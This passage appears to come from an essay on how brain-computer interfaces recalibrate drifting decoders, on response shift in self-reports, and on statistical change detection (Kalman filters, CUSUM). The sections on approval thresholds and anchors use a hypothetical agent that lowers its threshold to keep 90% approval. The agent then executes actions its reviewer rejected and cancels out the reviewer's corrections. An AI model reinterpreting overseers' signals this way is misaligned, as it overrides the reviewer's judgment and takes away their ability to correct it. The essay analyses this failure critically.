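On recordings from pairs of sessions, PRI-T did no better than alignment. All the methods recovered roughly 90% of the performance of supervised recalibration when tuning had changed little, but failed when it had changed a lot. Wilson and colleagues suspected that daily recalibration would work better because tuning changes fairly little from one day to the next.

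This was tested on a simulated user whose tuning changed by about 24° a day, a rate matched to T5's data. At that rate, almost nothing of the original tuning is left after 60 days. The table gives the average time to reach a target on day 60, with a limit of 10 seconds per attempt.

| Method | Adapting the first day's decoder directly | Recalibrating day by day |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 9.57 s | – |
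| Supervised recalibration | – | 1.54 s |
| Factor-analysis stabilization | 8.58 s | About twice as slow as supervised |
| RTI | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |

PRI-T's small lead over supervised recalibration is not statistically significant, but matching a method that uses the true targets is already impressive. The simulation made the task easier for all the methods because the tuning changed by a similar amount every day. Wilson and colleagues justify this by arguing that future implants will have many more electrodes, so their individual changes will average out.

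Daily alignment did worse because its errors add up. To align day 60's activity with day 0's, the software combines about 60 rotations, each slightly wrong. If each were off by 5° in a random direction, the total error would typically reach almost 40°. The method cannot detect this error because it compares each day's activity only with the previous day's.

Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation by running daily alignment until the decoder was at least 70° off, then trying each method for five more days. Even with plenty of data, alignment at best avoided adding new errors, while RTI and PRI-T removed most of the existing error. RTI and PRI-T fit each new decoder to guessed target positions on the screen, so the previous day's errors matter only if they make those guesses wrong.

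### How the user's corrections help

PRI-T and RTI work with a live user even though they get their pseudo-labels from the movements of the decoder they are repairing. Wilson and colleagues think this is because the user can see the cursor and steer it back when it veers off course, so its path ends up revealing the target. PRI-T failed on old recordings when the decoder was badly off. In those recordings, the user was reacting to a different decoder and couldn't correct the new one's mistakes.

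A simple calculation shows how much steering can achieve. Suppose a faulty decoder turns every movement by an angle *φ* and the user always aims straight at the target from wherever the cursor is. The cursor then spirals inwards, and its distance from the target shrinks at cos *φ* times the normal rate. With an error of 60° the cursor takes twice as long but still arrives, and the software can then label the whole path correctly. At 90° it circles the target forever. (These are angles on the screen, not angles between decoders' weights like the 71° above.)

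Jarosiewicz and colleagues found a similar threshold in a simulation with 80 neurons. When they randomly changed the preferred directions of a quarter or half of the neurons, RTI restored control in all 20 runs. With three quarters changed, it succeeded in 17 runs, and with all of them changed, in only 2. In those two runs, the cursor hit four targets by luck, which gave RTI a few correct labels. These improved the decoder and led to more hits, and within four rounds control was perfect.

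Their simulated user always aimed straight at the target, so a real user might do better by compensating for the faulty decoder. But the software still depends on the user succeeding at least some of the time. RTI also failed in Wilson and colleagues' simulation when the signals were very noisy, because there were too few successful selections to learn from. PRI-T did better because it can learn from the cursor's path towards a target even if the cursor never reaches it.

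### A month with T5

Wilson and colleagues then tested PRI-T with T5 over 28 days, comparing it with a fixed decoder and factor-analysis stabilization. T5 moved the cursor to random targets, whose positions the recalibration software did not use. PRI-T gave the fastest control throughout, and its lead was largest when his neural tuning had changed most. Stabilization's performance varied a lot and was sometimes no better than the fixed decoder's.

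This comparison was not quite fair, because PRI-T built on its previous decoder each time, while stabilization always aligned the new activity directly with the first day's. The evidence that errors build up in daily alignment therefore comes from the simulation, not from a person.

T5's signals also seem to have drifted away and then partly returned to their earlier pattern. With the fixed decoder, he needed 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 seconds on day 28. Software that permanently discards an old decoder may therefore lose one that could become useful again.

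Outside the laboratory, users choose their own cursor targets. Wilson and colleagues fitted new decoders to recordings of T11 writing emails, reading e-books and browsing the web, then tested them on recordings of tasks with known targets. With more data, PRI-T performed closer to a decoder fitted to the true targets, but never matched it. T11 did not use the new decoders to control a cursor, so he could not correct their mistakes.

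### When to recalibrate

A system that recalibrates only when necessary has to detect when control is getting worse without knowing what the user intends. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* proposes a score called MINDFUL for this. The software stores the distribution of brain activity from a period of good control, then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the distribution over the latest 60 seconds departs from it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

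The researchers compared this score with the angle between the cursor's movement and the direction of the target. When the score used both brain activity and the decoder's output, the correlation was 0.93 over 142 days of recordings from T11 and 0.72 over 28 days from T5. With brain activity alone, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.59.

T11's decoder worked well for about three months without recalibration, with a typical error of 27°. The error then rose to 88°, hardly better than moving at random. Daily recalibration in those first months would have been mostly unnecessary, and a warning signal could help avoid much of it. But MINDFUL uses only the distribution of the signals, so it can miss a change in their meaning that leaves the distribution intact, and a user who starts doing something different might trigger it.

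### Brain signals that mark an error

People's brains also react when they see a machine make a mistake, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up this reaction, called an error-related potential. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, used it to control a cursor with no calibration. The cursor moved by itself on a 5-by-5 grid, about one step every three seconds, while volunteers watched and judged whether each step brought it closer to a goal. The software started with no information about where the goal was or what that person's error signals looked like.

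The interface worked out the user's goal and the meaning of the brain signals together. For each possible goal, it labelled every past step as correct or wrong, then checked whether these labels sorted the brain signals into two distinct groups. The signals labelled as errors resemble each other if the goal is right, but a wrong goal usually mixes the two kinds of signal, so a classifier trained on most of the steps is bad at predicting the labels of the rest.

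Sometimes a wrong goal fits the brain signals as well as the right one. If the software assumes the opposite corner, almost every correct step counts as an error and every error as correct, so the signals fall into the same two groups with the labels swapped. Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-flipped planner and reward function have the same structure. Iturrate and colleagues could tell the two goals apart by using the outside knowledge that error signals are on average stronger than the signals that follow correct steps. A special action indicating that the cursor had reached the goal also helped.

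All eight volunteers started without prior calibration, and the researchers report that usable control was possible from the start. Once the software had identified a goal, it kept the labelled signals to find the next one faster. If it settled on a wrong goal, some of those labels were wrong. The method also requires volunteers to react similarly to the same kind of step throughout the session.

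### Using language to correct the decoder

Written language has far more structure than a series of cursor targets, so it provides better pseudo-labels. If a decoder produces "I would like a cup of tez", a language model can work out that the last word was probably "tea". *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn et al., 2023) describes a system called CORP that uses this principle. The participant, T5, imagined writing sentences by hand, a neural network turned his brain activity into letter probabilities, and two language models picked the most plausible sentence. After each sentence, the software retrained the neural network to produce the corrected text, mixing in older data so that the network would not forget what it had learned. This took about 9 seconds.

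Over 403 days and 15 monthly test sessions, CORP decoded 93.84% of words correctly, compared with about 73% for a fixed decoder. In a later analysis of the recordings, CORP had a word error rate of 3.7%. Retraining on the true sentences would have lowered this to 2.1%, so wrong pseudo-labels did only modest harm. Factor-analysis stabilization barely changed the error rate, perhaps because handwriting involves more complex activity than moving a cursor.

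Most of the benefit came from the language models. When Fan and colleagues retrained the network on its own uncorrected output, it got 19% of letters wrong, compared with 5% for the full system. T5 was copying ordinary English sentences, which suits a language model. Someone who writes in slang or uses many unusual names would probably get worse pseudo-labels.

### Nearly two years at home

The longest test so far of recalibration in everyday use involved T15, a man with ALS. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences by trying to speak, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job.

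After each sentence, T15 could correct the text before rating it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. The decoder learned in the background from sentences he confirmed as correct, so its labels came from him rather than from guesses. The software set aside about a third of new sentences for testing and kept an updated decoder only if it did better on them. Of all his sentences, 53% were correct immediately and another 13% were correct after he edited them.

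The user still has to give a quick rating for this recalibration, though that is much less of a burden than a calibration task. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, points out that confirmation has to be reliable and that every update still takes some of the user's time. T15 said he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences, but the researchers couldn't check this. Long sentences are also less likely to be decoded perfectly, so the confirmed sentences are not a random sample of what he wanted to say, and the decoder may get less training on long ones.

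T15 also changed the channel himself, switching over time from trying to speak aloud to moving his face silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In tests with set sentences, accuracy was above 99% when he vocalised and reached 96.5% when he spoke silently. He changed his behaviour on purpose, but his goal was still to get his words onto the screen.

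T15 calibrated his cursor and click controls each day with known targets, rather than having the cursor decoder learn in the background. Calibration took about 17 minutes in total with a linear decoder and 9 minutes after the researchers replaced it with a neural network.

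## When does recalibration erase a real change of goal?

Recalibration software treats some feature of the user's intentions as fixed, and treats any apparent change in it as drift in the channel. If the user's intentions have changed, the software erases a real change of goal along with the drift. This could hardly happen in most of the tests with T5, because researchers chose his targets and sentences. In everyday use, each recalibration method can erase a different kind of change.

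| Method | What it assumes about the user | What it can erase |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised recalibration | Aims at the target on the screen | Anything the user would rather do |
| Measuring a baseline at rest | Wants no movement while relaxed | Little, if the user really is relaxed |
| Subtracting a running average | Moves equally in all directions | A lasting preference for one direction |
| Distribution alignment | Makes each movement as often as before | A change in how often the user wants each movement |
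| Target inference (RTI and PRI-T) | Heads for one target at a time | Movement without a target, such as drawing a circle |
| Language-model correction | Writes likely sentences | New names and unusual wording |

### Subtracting the average

Suppose a decoder works perfectly, but its user now wants to go right more often than left, so the average intended velocity is 0.3 of full speed to the right. Software that subtracts a running average removes this 0.3 as if it were bias. When the user rests, the cursor drifts left at 0.3 of full speed. When the user intends full speed, the cursor moves at only 0.7 of it to the right and at 1.3 times it to the left.

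**decoded velocity = intended velocity + bias**

**corrected velocity = decoded velocity − its average = intended velocity − average intended velocity**

Subtracting the average removes the bias, as it should, but it also removes the user's average intention. More data would only make the software remove that intention more precisely. The user can't fix this by pushing harder. If they add 0.3 to every push to make up for the correction, the average rises to 0.6 and the software soon subtracts 0.6.

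*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* gives the update rule for one such correction, which the researchers used with T5 and another participant, T7. The bias estimate moves towards the latest velocity with a time constant of 30 seconds, and faster movements shift it more. If full speed is 1 and a user keeps trying to move the cursor to the right at full speed, it slows to half speed after 30 seconds and quarter speed after 90.

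This can't happen on an ordinary screen, because the cursor reaches the edge within seconds and the user has to bring it back, which keeps the average close to zero whatever the user prefers. But T7's software also recentred the cursor, and someone who never has to steer back can have a lopsided average unless the researchers choose a balanced set of targets.

Wilson and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how biased T5's old decoders had become. If T5 moved more in one direction during a session, even a well-calibrated decoder would have looked biased. They could subtract his real preference for that direction from the measured bias because they knew where the targets were, but nobody knows this in everyday use.

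Measuring the baseline while the user relaxes avoids the problem, because the directions they have recently favoured don't affect it. But this requires a moment when the user's intention is known. *Decoding arm speed during reaching* notes that a resting rate may not be available in practical use, when people move spontaneously.

### Keeping approvals at 90%

T5's interface also had to detect when he wanted to click. After each calibration block, the software set the threshold at the 93rd percentile of the estimated click probabilities, so about 7% of moments in that block were above it. This is reasonable if the task determines how often people click. But if a user chose to click twice as often, resetting the threshold would still put only about 7% of moments above it.

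The same mistake can happen with the software company's reviewer. Suppose the reviewer scores each proposal instead of approving or rejecting it. The score is the reviewer's risk tolerance minus the risk shown on the screen, and the agent treats any score above 0 as approval. As in the earlier example, the reviewer's tolerance falls from 90 to 60, and approvals fall from 90% to 60%.

If the agent's developers consider 90% a healthy approval rate, the agent lowers its threshold from 0 to −30. It then carries out every action with a risk below 90 again, including 30 in every 100 that the reviewer scored as unacceptable. The new threshold would be right if the redesigned screen had caused the drop instead.

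An agent can aim for 90% approval without making this error. It could also reach 90% by proposing only actions with a risk below about 67, since the reviewer would approve nine tenths of those. This would respect the reviewer's new tolerance, because the agent would change its own behaviour without reinterpreting the reviewer's scores.

Developers can still undo a wrong correction if they keep the original scores and a log of every adjustment. The log matters most when a tolerance falls gradually. A daily adjustment of one point would probably worry nobody, but after 30 days the log would show that either the reviewer or the channel has moved by 30 points.

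### Matching distributions

Distribution alignment can erase preferences even if the average stays the same, because it is meant to match the whole distribution of signals. For example, a signal might run from "hard left" to "hard right", and a user who went left and right equally often on the reference day might now go right 70% of the time. A flexible method that keeps the signals in order and matches the two distributions exactly would turn the leftmost half of today's signals into leftward movements. That half contains all the signals the user meant as left and the weakest of those meant as right, so one movement in five would go the wrong way.

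Factor-analysis stabilization would erase less of a real change here, because it aligns patterns by rotation, which can't turn a lopsided distribution into an even one. A more flexible correction can repair more complicated drift, but it can also erase more kinds of real change.

PRI-T does not have this problem when a user comes to prefer the right-hand side of the screen, because it starts by treating every square as an equally likely target. Wilson and colleagues mention that for typing, the software could instead use how often one letter follows another, but they decided against this to keep the method general. It would probably have made the guesses more accurate for ordinary text and less accurate for unusual text.

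### When the usual word wins

Language-model correction does use such expectations. Suppose a woman who has always signed her messages "Sarah" decides to spell her name "Sara". A language model trained on her old messages favours "Sarah" by 1,000 to 1, while her brain signals favour "Sara" by 100 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 1 for "Sarah", so the system writes the old spelling.

The software prints "Sarah" and then retrains the decoder to produce "Sarah" from the brain activity with which she wrote "Sara". If this halves the strength of the evidence, her signals favour the new spelling, "Sara", by only 50 to 1 next time, and the overall odds favour "Sarah" by 20 to 1. After another round those odds rise to 40 to 1, so each attempt to use the new spelling makes the next one less likely to succeed.

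One sentence probably has a smaller effect than this in Fan and colleagues' system, which mixes new sentences with older data. But the system's first language model has a fixed vocabulary of 130,000 words, so it normally can't produce a name outside that vocabulary, however clear the signal is.

Fan and colleagues tested how much wrong labels matter by randomly changing letters in the true sentences and retraining the decoder on them. The decoder made more errors, almost in proportion to the errors in the labels, but the language model corrected many of the decoder's errors. The researchers therefore don't expect label quality to be a major concern in practice. That conclusion may not hold for errors like "Sarah", which aren't random. The decoder would learn the same mistake every time, and the language model would not correct it because it caused the mistake in the first place.

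The software could do better by combining evidence across attempts instead of deciding afresh each time. Two attempts at 100 to 1 combine to give 10,000 to 1, enough to outweigh the language model's 1,000 to 1, but only if the attempts are independent. If a faulty electrode hides the final "h", it will hide it every time, and ten attempts provide no more evidence than one. Repetition alone therefore can't distinguish a lasting fault from a new habit. She could settle the matter by correcting the text herself, as T15 did with his sentences.

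### Response shift

Psychologists have the same problem when they ask people to rate themselves before and after an event. Vanier and colleagues trace the idea to Golembiewski's 1976 typology of change in research on organisations. Suppose employees rate their manager's openness lower than they did last year. In an alpha change, the manager has become less open. In a beta change, the employees are judging more strictly, perhaps after meeting a more open manager elsewhere. In a gamma change, they now mean something different by "openness".

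In 1979, Howard and colleagues described a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they said the course had helped. Howard thought the course had changed their standard for dogmatism. He proposed asking people after the course to rate how dogmatic they had been before it, so that both ratings would use the new standard. This method, called a then-test, relies on the person's memory of their earlier self.

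Memory is not a very reliable guide to a person's past state. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people infer their past state from their present one and how much they expect to have changed. Someone who expects a course to help but learns nothing from it may decide they were worse before. On a then-test, this would look like a changed standard.

In 1999, Sprangers and Schwartz gave the most influential account of response shift, which has three parts. Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard, as with the back pain that seemed milder after renal colic. Reprioritization is a change in how much different things matter to the person. For example, after a car crash that leaves lasting disability, friendships may become more important to someone's quality of life than physical ability. Reconceptualization is a change in what a concept covers for the person, as when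 someone who has had depression starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

Vanier and colleagues' table of concepts defines reprioritization as a change in the respondent's values. *Response shifting* (2026), a review of 14 qualitative studies, connects it with people rearranging their life priorities as their health changes. Researchers running a medical trial may reasonably want to separate reprioritization from a change in health. For an AI system that serves the patient, however, reprioritization is a change of goal, and a system that used the same methods to clean its data could remove the changes it needs to learn about.

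Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) note in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* that therapy often sets out to change patients' values and frames of reference, so a response shift may be part of the benefit.

### Testing whether the questions still mean the same

Frans Oort developed a widely used statistical test for response shift. It treats each answer on a questionnaire as

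**answer = intercept + loading × level of the thing measured + noise**

A question's loading is how strongly its answer depends on the thing being measured, such as fatigue. Its intercept is the expected answer when fatigue is at the zero point of its scale. If people's standards change, the intercept should move. If a symptom becomes more or less important to how they think about fatigue, the loading of the question about that symptom should change, and if the symptom drops out of the concept altogether, the loading should fall to zero.

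Researchers first fit this model to the answers from both dates. They then force the intercepts, loadings and amounts of noise to be the same on both dates, a condition called measurement invariance. If the model now fits significantly worse, they let these numbers differ one at a time until the fit recovers, as *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* explains. They use the questions for which these numbers stayed the same to estimate how much the level itself has changed.

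In *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue*, Müller, Verdam and colleagues (2022) applied the test to three trials, one with 222 chronic fatigue syndrome patients, one with 123 breast cancer patients and one with 107 type 1 diabetes patients. Patients answered eight questions about fatigue before and after therapy or a waiting period, for a total score between 8 and 56. In the chronic fatigue trial, the average score fell from 50.3 to 36.9 with therapy and from 49.7 to 44.6 without it.

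The researchers found a response shift in all three therapy groups and in none of the waiting groups. "Physically, I feel exhausted" became less important to the measurement of fatigue in the chronic fatigue trial, and "I tire easily" became more important in the other two trials. Adjusting for these shifts did not change the estimated benefit of therapy. Verdam and colleagues had also expected shifts only in treated patients, but some control groups in their trials showed them too.

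Response shifts seem to be common but small. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, found that 130 of 150 studies reported at least one. The studies examined 4,868 possible effects, or about 32 each, so about 80% of studies would find at least one by chance if the tests were independent and used the usual 5% threshold. But 16% of all the tests detected a response shift, roughly three times the rate expected by chance, so some of the shifts are probably real. Typical changes in people's standards were 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and changes in priorities or concepts were usually smaller.

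Oort's test can't detect a shift that affects every question equally. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* points out that the model then treats the shift as a change in the level of what is being measured. If a redesigned screen added 30 points of risk to every kind of proposal, the effect would therefore look like a change in the reviewer's tolerance.

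The test can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real change of mind as a measurement problem. If the screen adds 30 points only to proposals to delete data, the test can identify those proposals as the odd ones out. But a reviewer who has become more cautious only about deletions would produce the same pattern, and the test would treat it the same way, because it counts whatever most of the answers have in common as the real change.

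### Do the anchors stay still?

Anchoring vignettes are meant to measure a person's standard directly. People rate short descriptions of imaginary patients on the same scale they use for themselves. The descriptions never change, so if someone rates the same imaginary patient as healthier than before, their standard has probably moved. The method assumes that people judge the imaginary patients by the standard they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands the descriptions the same way.

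*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between eight countries in Africa and Asia. A system that follows one person has an easier task, because that person only has to understand the descriptions the same way each time.

Even that may be too much to expect. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, asked patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 vignettes, and 93 of them rated the vignettes again three to six months later. The researchers thought response shift was likely because they had chosen patients whose doctors expected their health to change. For 13 of the 16 vignettes, the average rating did not change significantly. But individual patients often gave quite different ratings the second time. The agreement between a patient's two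 ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was never above 0.55 and was below 0.40 for nine vignettes.

Patients also explained their ratings aloud, but this didn't help. Three researchers compared 20 patients' explanations and could not agree on what would count as a change in reasoning. A patient who mentioned a different detail the second time might have changed their priorities or just picked another example.

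Averaging over more vignettes would reduce the noise. The change in a patient's rating of a single vignette had a standard deviation of about 21 points out of 100. If the errors in different vignettes were independent, averaging all 16 would reduce that to about 5 points, small enough to detect a large shift in one person's general standard. Careful wording may also help. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* reports only small changes in people's ratings over time, using vignettes that covered several aspects of health at once and reminding people to identify with the person described.

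The agent's developers could build similar anchors by occasionally showing the reviewer a proposal from last year. This would control for changes in the mix of proposals, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewer's goal or some other part of the channel had changed. When a patient rates the health of an imaginary patient, the rating separates how they use the scale from how healthy they are. The reviewer's verdict on an old proposal, however, depends on the tolerance that may have changed.

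A better anchor would be a judgement that does not depend on risk tolerance, such as the reviewer's estimate of how likely an old command is to lose data. If this estimate has jumped since the redesign, the screen is the likely cause. If it has stayed the same while approvals have fallen, the reviewer probably tolerates less risk. The estimate could also change because the reviewer has learned something new about how dangerous such commands are.

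### Why a value is harder to track than a cursor target

A cursor user reaches a target within seconds and confirms it with a click. At 1.5 seconds per target, each 400-second practice block in Wilson and colleagues' simulation would give the software more than 250 examples of a completed goal. A reviewer, by contrast, might change their risk tolerance once a year, and no click confirms that an agent has understood it correctly. Vanier and colleagues point out that engineers calibrate an instrument against a standard of known accuracy, but the only standard for a self-report is the respondent.

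The engineers' task is also easier because a user's target changes every second or two, while the tuning of their neurons changes over days. The software can therefore average over hundreds of targets before the tuning has changed much. A person's values and the way they express them may both change over months. If they do, no averaging period can smooth out the changes in values while still tracking the changes in expression.

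Cursor users also see mistakes immediately and steer against them, which is why PRI-T can recover from a bad decoder. A reviewer may not find out for months that an agent has misread them, and may never learn about useful actions it has stopped proposing. Reviewers can correct the agent only by rejecting proposals or scoring them lower, and this doesn't work if the agent keeps resetting its threshold to maintain 90% approval. If a reviewer takes another 30 points off every score, the next reset moves the threshold from −30 to −60.

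## How can statistics separate noise from a lasting change?

Noise scatters a person's answers around one level, while a lasting change moves that level. Either can make today's answer differ from yesterday's, but they produce different patterns over a longer series. Statisticians can use those patterns to estimate how much of the variation is noise and when a change began.

### Slow change

Suppose the reviewer scores one routine proposal a day, and the scores vary around a level that wanders slowly. The simplest model of this is a random walk plus noise:

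**today's level = yesterday's level + step**

**today's score = today's level + noise**

The steps have mean zero and variance *q*, and the noise has mean zero and variance *r*. All the steps and noise terms are independent of each other. If *q* is zero, the level never moves.

The level is hidden, but both variances can be estimated from the differences between consecutive scores. Each difference is one step plus today's noise minus yesterday's noise, so its variance is *q* + 2*r*. Today's noise appears again in tomorrow's difference with a minus sign, so consecutive differences have a covariance of −*r*. The covariance is negative because a score that was high by luck tends to drop back the next day, whereas a real step stays.

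For example, suppose the daily differences in two reviewers' scores both have a variance of 9. If the first reviewer's consecutive differences have a covariance of −4, then the noise variance *r* is 4 and the variance of daily changes in the underlying level, *q*, is 9 − 8 = 1. If the second reviewer's covariance is −1, then *r* is 1 and *q* is 9 − 2 = 7. Both reviewers' scores vary equally from day to day, but most of that variation comes from noise for the first reviewer and from changes in the underlying level for the second.

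Small steps are hard to detect from one day to the next. The first reviewer's daily differences have a variance of 9, and it would be 8 if the level never moved. But steps add up over time and noise doesn't, so the variance of differences over *k* days is *kq* + 2*r*. Over 16 days, the first reviewer's variance is 24, and it would still be 8 if the level never moved. Vaisey and Kiley used the same fact when they compared survey answers from two and four years apart.

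### How much weight should a new score get?

A system that tracks the level has to decide how far to move its estimate after each new score. For the random walk above, with bell-shaped steps and noise, the best rule is the Kalman filter:

**new estimate = old estimate + gain × (new score − old estimate)**

The gain is a number between 0 and 1. It equals the uncertainty about the level just before the new score, divided by that same uncertainty plus *r*. After a while the gain settles at a constant value, where each score removes exactly as much uncertainty as each step adds. This gives

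**gain² / (1 − gain) = *q* / *r***

The gain is 0.62 when the steps and the noise have equal variance, and 0.39 when the steps have a quarter of the noise variance.

With a gain of 0.62, the estimate takes three scores to cover 90% of a sudden jump, compared with five for a gain of 0.39. But a higher gain also makes the estimate follow noise more closely. When the true level is fixed, the estimate's variance around it is 0.45*r* for the higher gain and 0.24*r* for the lower one.

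Scores from a real reviewer would also arrive at irregular times. *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Weber, Waade and colleagues, 2023) handles this by multiplying the step variance by the time since the last observation. If *q* is a quarter of *r* and the reviewer returns after 14 days, the first new score should get a weight of about 0.80 instead of 0.39, because the level has had two weeks to move.

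### Mistaking noise for change, and change for noise

To set the gain, a system needs to know *q* and *r*. Weber and colleagues point out that most models of learning have estimated only one of them. Piray and Daw built a model that estimates both at once, described in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (2021). They call the noise stochasticity and the movement of the level volatility. Both make outcomes more surprising, but the model can tell them apart because movement makes consecutive outcomes more alike and noise makes them less alike.

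Piray and Daw then disabled one part of the model at a time. When they held its noise estimate constant, the model treated extra noise as movement, so its gain rose when it should have fallen. When they held its movement estimate constant, it treated faster movement as noise, so its gain fell when it should have risen. An AI assistant could have the first fault if its developers assume the same amount of noise for every user, and it would then react most strongly to the users whose answers are least informative.

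The model also explains two results from animal experiments that seem to conflict. Hall and Pearce trained rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone. When the shock later became stronger, the rats learned this faster if they had just had a few unexpected trials without a shock. In other experiments, animals that had received a reward after only some of the cues adjusted more slowly than usual when the rewards stopped. In the model, a sudden break in a regular pattern is evidence of change, while steady irregularity is evidence of noise.

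People can make the distinction too, but not always. *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans* (2024), by the same researchers, reports two large experiments in which participants separated the two sources from outcomes alone. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025), 70 people chose between two shapes to win money and avoid losing it. They correctly gave recent outcomes more weight when the underlying amounts moved faster, but didn't consistently give them less weight when the noise increased. A statistical model reproduced this behaviour when the researchers made its estimates of noise and movement coarser, so people may have been trying to allow for noise but estimating it badly.

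Different instructions may explain some of the disagreement. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) used a game in which a hidden bird drops bags of coins and people move a bucket to catch them. Players learn from the game's story that the bird moves around and that wind blows the bags off course, so they know there are two causes to separate. Pulcu and Browning's participants had no such explanation.

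Even with this help, many people got it wrong. Fang and Piray classed 526 of the 2,532 players as responding correctly to both noise and movement. Another 349 were blind to noise and reacted more strongly to each bag when the wind got worse, and 315 were blind to movement and reacted less when the bird moved more. The rest fitted none of the three groups. The noise-blind players scored slightly higher on anxiety and depression than the movement-blind ones, and slightly lower on gambling and similar problems.

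These groups may not be distinct types of people. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the same cut-offs would put about 330 players in each blind group if sensitivity to wind and sensitivity to the bird's movement followed independent bell curves. Measurement error probably also put some players in these groups, since each person's classification rests on only four blocks of play.

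A wrong estimate of noise also affects which options a system tries. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) simulated agents that repeatedly chose between options whose values drifted. An agent that did not account for noise tried the noisiest options 2.6 times as often as an agent that estimated both noise and drift. An assistant with this fault might keep experimenting on the users whose reactions are the least informative.

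### When the signal is only yes or no

Graded scores can become noisier while their average stays the same, but the variance of approve-or-reject decisions depends entirely on the approval rate. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at 90% approval and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at 60%. More misclicks therefore change the approval rate. If a reviewer who would approve 90% of proposals starts pressing the wrong button one time in eight, recorded approvals fall to 80%.

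*Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes* criticises earlier models for handling yes-or-no data with improvised versions of methods meant for continuous outcomes. Fang and Piray's second study used a model designed for two outcomes. In its game, a hidden sea lion leaves treasure on one side of a beach and occasionally switches sides, while waves sometimes move the treasure. On average, the 723 participants reacted more to each outcome when the sea lion switched often and less when the waves were stronger. They could do this because a switch puts treasure on the other side several times in a row, while waves produce isolated exceptions.

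### Adding up evidence for a sudden change

Once its gain has settled, a Kalman filter adjusts its estimate by the same fraction of each prediction error, however large the error. This suits a quantity that drifts gradually, but it is less suited to sudden changes, such as when a reviewer reads about another firm's deleted database and may change their mind within hours.

The best-known method for detecting sudden changes comes from factory inspection. Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a measurement fell outside set limits, regardless of earlier measurements. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from many measurements instead, a method now called CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

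Suppose the agent's developers want to detect a fall in approvals from 90% to 60%. A rejection is four times as likely after the change (40% compared with 10%), so each rejection adds the natural logarithm of 4 (1.39) to a running total. An approval is only two thirds as likely after the change, so each approval subtracts 0.41. If the developers knew when the change might have happened, they could start the total from that moment.

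They don't know that, so CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the strongest case for a change. If the sum since some earlier decision has become negative, the case is stronger without those decisions. The method therefore starts again from zero:

**new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + evidence from the latest decision)**

The sum starts at zero, and the decisions reject, approve, approve, reject, reject bring it to 1.39, 0.98, 0.58, 1.96 and 3.35. The agent raises an alarm once the sum reaches a threshold. The best estimate of the change point is the first decision after the sum was last at zero.

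While the reviewer still approves 90% of proposals, each decision lowers the sum by 0.23 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After the change, each decision raises it by

**0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.31**

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old decisions, the same measure that the MINDFUL score uses for brain signals. Its unit here is the nat, the natural-logarithm version of the bit.

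### Fewer false alarms or faster detection

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. A threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ decisions between false alarms, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025). After the change, the sum rises by about 0.31 per decision, so detection takes roughly log γ / 0.31 decisions.

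| Average decisions between false alarms | Threshold | Decisions needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 4.6 | About 15 |
| At least 1,000 | 6.9 | About 22 |
| At least 10,000 | 9.2 | About 30 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore requires only about seven more decisions. This matters for a system with many users. If 1,000 reviewers each make 50 decisions a day, the middle threshold could produce up to 50 false alarms a day and the highest up to 5. The acceptable number depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

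The trade-off between false alarms and detection delay is worse for smaller changes. A fall from 90% to 80% provides only 0.044 nats of evidence per decision, so cutting false alarms tenfold means detection takes about 50 more decisions. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The change is too small to see by eye, and a related method took around 500 observations to detect it.

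Under the right conditions, no other method can do much better than CUSUM. No detector can be the fastest for every possible moment of change, as Tartakovsky and colleagues explain, so Gary Lorden judged detectors by their worst case, the longest average delay over all possible change points and all possible histories before the change. In 1971 he considered detectors whose false alarms are at least γ observations apart on average. He proved that as γ grows, their best achievable worst-case delay approaches log γ divided by the information per observation, and that CUSUM achieves it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result of its kind. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ.

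Both proofs assume that the observations are independent and that we know their distribution before and after the change. A reviewer's decisions are unlikely to satisfy either assumption.

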